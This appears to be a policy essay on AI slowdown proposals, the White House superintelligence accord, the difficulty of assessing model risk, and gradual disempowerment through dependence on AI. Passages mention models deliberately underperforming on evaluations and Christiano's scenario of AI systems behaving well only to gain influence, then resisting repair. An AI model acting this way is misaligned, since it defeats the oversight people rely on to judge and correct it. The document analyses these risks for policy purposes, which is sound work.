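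On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

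None of these promises limits how soon a company may train or release a model. Amodei cites the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works alongside the staff. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord also has no penalties, no supervising agency and no named auditors. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the promises law later.

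Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he has continued to support rapid AI development and more data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At the signing, he said the race with China would probably have no second place.

Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, and he would pair any slowdown with export controls on advanced chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. Both points suggest that the United States could slow down briefly without falling behind, though they rest on the group's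 own estimates and wouldn't justify a long slowdown.

Other critics want stricter limits than Amodei does. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, who thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A ban would not require agreement on the length of a waiting period, but someone would still have to decide which models surpass human abilities, preferably before companies finish training them.

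A company that helps write the rules that limit it has a conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's November essay. But he says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, a draft that would override some state laws and let the government block models only in narrow circumstances. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some newer ideas because the company was still working out how to turn them into law. He said the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei now says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Whether Anthropic lobbies for such a law will be better evidence of its intentions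 than the essay.

Some employees also want someone other than the companies to make the decision. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress. Even a company that wants to slow down has reason to prefer a law, because it would also bind competitors.

### Whether a risk limit and a deadline can both hold

A regulator worried about foreign rivals has to limit delay as well as danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks under what conditions such a regulator can promise both a deadline for reaching each level of capability and a ceiling on the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

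The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work. The AI Futures Project estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. Li Gan allows a further 12 months of delay, because China would need about a year to catch up, which gives the regulator 30 months in total.

Without new safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times (log₂ 57). In the main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Safety research would have to be at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30),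 and in practice more, because the company also needs computing power to build the models.

Li Gan finds that a company can come close to this minimum by doing safety research first and then following the development path it would have taken at full speed. This works because the company's computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If that power quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of it to match the research it would have done with half of the original amount, and can use the rest for safety. Delaying safety research until later models are available might make it more productive, but leaves the earlier models less protected.

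If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value they would have received from AI in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start are enough, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

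These results depend heavily on guesses. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model also represents the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the rival can't speed up or slow down in response. The model is more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know before promising both safety and speed.

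Allotting fixed shares of computing power makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on risk makes the risk predictable but leaves the delay uncertain. Enforcing a ceiling also requires measuring the risk itself, whereas an adaptive speed limit only requires measuring the pace of scaling up.

### Checking whether a model is safe enough

An assessor could not show from a company's record that its risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1% a month. By the 3/N rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe. The company would replace its models many times in those years, so assessors have to judge the risk from tests, incidents and the company's safeguards.

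METR already assesses frontier companies' risks, using information the companies share voluntarily. But its risk report gave no numerical estimates, as AI Futures Project noted in August, so a regulator couldn't have used it to tell whether a company's monthly probability of catastrophe was below 1%. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, The Straits Times reports. That gives METR more to examine, but it still has no agreed way to estimate that probability from its findings.

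Tests can also mislead, because a company could make a model deliberately underperform when assessors measure its ability to do AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Companies also write risk reports about themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says these reports often reveal embarrassing facts, but doubts that a law could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. Evaluators inside the company could check the reports, but thezvi says companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

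Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that if nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is, any system that approves models one at a time may let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their colleagues included such a system in their August proposals, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

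Until assessors can measure risk better, there is a good case for cruder rules about dates and computing power. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it waited 90 days before using a model for research. The auditor can't tell from those records whether 90 days were enough, so the regulator would still need the power to extend the wait if the evaluators found something worrying.

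## Checking whether separate decisions add up to dependence nobody can reverse

Even if governments slowed frontier AI development, services could keep becoming more dependent on existing models. A whole country could become unable to do without them even if every hospital, bank and ministry made sensible decisions, because each one plans its fallback assuming the others still have theirs.

The emergency dispatch service needs six months to hire and train the 28 dispatchers it lacks. Suppose a country has 1,000 services like it, and each has written "six months" in its register. That estimate is accurate if one service loses its AI system. If they all lose their systems at once, they need 28,000 new dispatchers. If the country's training courses produce 4,000 a year, the last service will wait seven years.

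No single service has much reason to fix this. Employing 28 spare dispatchers at £40,000 each would cost a service £1.12 million a year, and much of the benefit would go to other services that could borrow those dispatchers in an emergency.

### How a society loses its alternatives

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such decisions could spread through an economy and a state. The spread starts with competition. A bank that pays people to check its AI's decisions has higher costs than a bank that doesn't, and customers can't easily see the benefit. The cautious bank eventually cuts the checkers or loses business to rivals that already have. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, especially in defence.

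Skills can start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace them. If young people expect software to take over emergency dispatch within a few years, fewer of them will train as dispatchers and colleges will close their courses. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The shortage of dispatchers then gives emergency services another reason to buy the software.

Public bodies can lose their experts even when they face no competition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines government in about 2049, argues that institutions will remove human judgement if they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and that eventually nobody will have the expertise or standing to challenge the AI's decisions.

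The last step is political. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse. Mutinies are rare, but a government that knows one is possible has a reason to keep its people reasonably content. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand can apparently survive such a change in revenue.

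In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two obstacles to going back. People may have no other way to get the work done, or the systems now doing it may be able to stop them from switching back. The dispatch services face only the first obstacle, which is serious but ends after seven years, when the last dispatcher finishes training. Arguments that the loss could be permanent rely mostly on the second.

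### Christiano's breakdown and Kulveit's slow decline

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. In its first half, AI gets very good at whatever is easy to measure. Reported crime falls and profits rise, but people gradually lose the ability to tell whether their lives are actually improving, or to change course if they aren't.

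The second half describes a sudden breakdown after long dependence. Engineers fix small failures as they occur, so people keep extending the systems' use and may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them. Eventually people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts a few systems, and their failures expose others to conditions that were absent from their training. Christiano adds that some systems may have been seeking influence all along and behaving well because that helped them gain it. Once people can't recover from a collapse, good behaviour may no longer serve that aim.

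Even if no system had hidden aims, a shared bug could cause a collapse like this by stopping a country's dispatch, power and payments together. But engineers could fix the bug and restart the systems, so the disaster would probably not be permanent. A permanent collapse depends on systems that resist repair, which is the more disputed assumption. Critics also object that the essay doesn't say which shocks a society could recover from, and that the most influential systems would lose the most in a collapse. Christiano himself thought people would most likely align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

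Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people have less money to spend and less power to refuse, and the systems can drift away from what people want even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

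Another premise is that one part of society can't be trusted to correct the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their AI profits lobbying for rules that increase those profits. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence, and perhaps the means to survive. They think limits on AI's role would be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it.

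### What the critics say

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats following an AI's advice as disempowering only if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, a patient who accepts a correct diagnosis from an AI has lost nothing important.

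*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also replies that because the decline is gradual, people can deal with the problems as they appear. This works only if the remedy is faster than the decline. A government that notices the shortage of dispatchers today still has to wait seven years to have all the dispatchers it needs. Other critics expect people to ask trustworthy AI advisers where society is heading and to change course if the answer is bad. That would help a government that wants to know, but it wouldn't make rival firms or countries agree to act on the advice.

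Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, people head towards disaster without strikes, political movements or serious conflict, although earlier technologies provoked plenty of all three. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

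Events of the past few months support Jedlička on this point. School districts have restricted AI, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but expect economic power to weaken the resistance. Much may depend on when people resist. New York could ban AI from its elementary schools because its teachers still know how to teach without it, but a ban on AI dispatch would be much harder once the dispatchers had gone. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that shape a technology's future, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

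Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Neither figure comes from a measurement. A reader discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* on the LessWrong forum wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. That seems fair, because without them nobody can tell which guess the evidence supports.

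### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower and more manageable change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes could do serious harm, because developers can't learn by letting a system fail on real patients or passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

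They also doubt that competition must end badly. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo has been cautious and has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records.

Much of the 2026 evidence fits the claim about slow adoption. Waymo still serves only some American cities after about two decades of development, Utah is expanding its AI prescriptions in small stages, and few of the UK financial firms surveyed give AI agents broad autonomy.

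AI is spreading faster in office work. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly insist on measuring how much people use AI as well as how many have tried it. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Daily use at work grew by more than half in the year to August 2026, though from a low base. Some of that use is probably in banks, hospitals and utilities.

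In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the failed sepsis-warning program to show why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before any outsider evaluated it. The essay also excludes military AI, but the US Defense Department came to rely on Claude so heavily that removing it took seven months.

Slow adoption doesn't prevent irreversible dependence either, as electricity shows. The slow pace did give people time to build backup generators, write safety codes and train repair crews. A country that takes 20 years to automate its dispatch services will also have 20 years to prepare, but it will still end up with no dispatchers if it spends that time laying them off.

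Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare. Their main policy is resilience, which means acting now to cope better with surprises later, and they want to avoid concentrating power in a few companies. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry about relying on human approval. They expect that if people had to approve every AI decision, they would either rubber-stamp the decisions or lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer monitoring, automatic cut-offs and systems that default to a safe state. They also concede that regulators could act too late if adoption were rapid, and call its rate "a key metric to track". A government following that advice should also track the loss of fallbacks, which can be rapid even when adoption is slow.

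### How 272 experts rated over-reliance

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

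Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses something. The five-year limit may also matter, because one expert warned that over-reliance becomes "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized", and that process could be well under way by 2030 without having killed anyone.

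The category is also a poor match for society-wide dependence. It includes emotional attachment to chatbots and trust in AI during a medical emergency, while a separate category covers the loss of human agency. Its 20th place therefore doesn't mean experts dismissed the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The probabilities need more caution than the rankings. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, within five years, even assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). Saeri and colleagues say the risks are probably correlated, which could make the true figure much lower. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than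 skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% of those surveyed were from Europe or North America.

### Checks a government could run

A government doesn't have to settle this dispute to find out whether its country could still go back. It can collect evidence on four things:

| Check | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
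| Share of critical functions with a tested fallback | Surprise drills at a random sample of organisations | Far fewer pass than their registers suggest |
| Replacement time by sector | Staff, trainees and equipment available if every organisation needs them at once | It is longer than the sector can tolerate |
| Supplier concentration | Tracing each function to its underlying model and data centre | One failure would stop more services than reserves could cover |
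| Recent withdrawals | How long each one took, and what replaced the system | The replacement was always another AI system |

The first check requires relatively few drills. Suppose every critical service in a country reports a working fallback, and inspectors run drills at 50 of them chosen at random. If 30 pass, the share of all critical services with a working fallback is probably between 46% and 72%, which is precise enough to show that the reports are wrong. Some drills should cover several neighbouring services on the same day, in case they all plan to call on the same people.

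The seven-year wait for dispatchers is an example of the second check. A sector's replacement time can't be found by averaging the times in its members' registers, because each member estimates its own time as if nobody else were hiring.

For the third, a useful measure is the chance that two randomly chosen services rely on the same supplier, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. If five dispatch products each have a fifth of the market, the chance that two services use the same product is 20%. If three of those products run on the same language model and the other two each run on a different one, the chance that two services share a model is 44% (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A government that counted only product names would underestimate the concentration by more than half.

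Recent withdrawals are only partly reassuring. The Defense Department replaced Claude with other companies' models, which shows that it could change suppliers but gives little evidence of whether it could manage without AI. California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because riders had other ways to travel. Neither case involved a whole sector returning a critical function to people. A government could try this on a small scale, for example by having one region answer its emergency calls without AI for a week, keeping the system on standby in case dispatchers fell behind.

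These checks cover Christiano's first obstacle, the lack of alternatives. For the political side, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become, since people can't contest laws they can't understand. These figures are harder to interpret, because nobody knows what level would be dangerous. More familiar statistics, such as wages, could be falsely comforting: in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything.

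Trainee numbers may give an earlier warning than wages. If the country's dispatch courses shrank from 4,000 trainees a year to 2,000, the time needed to replace the AI systems would double to 14 years, even if no dispatch service changed anything.
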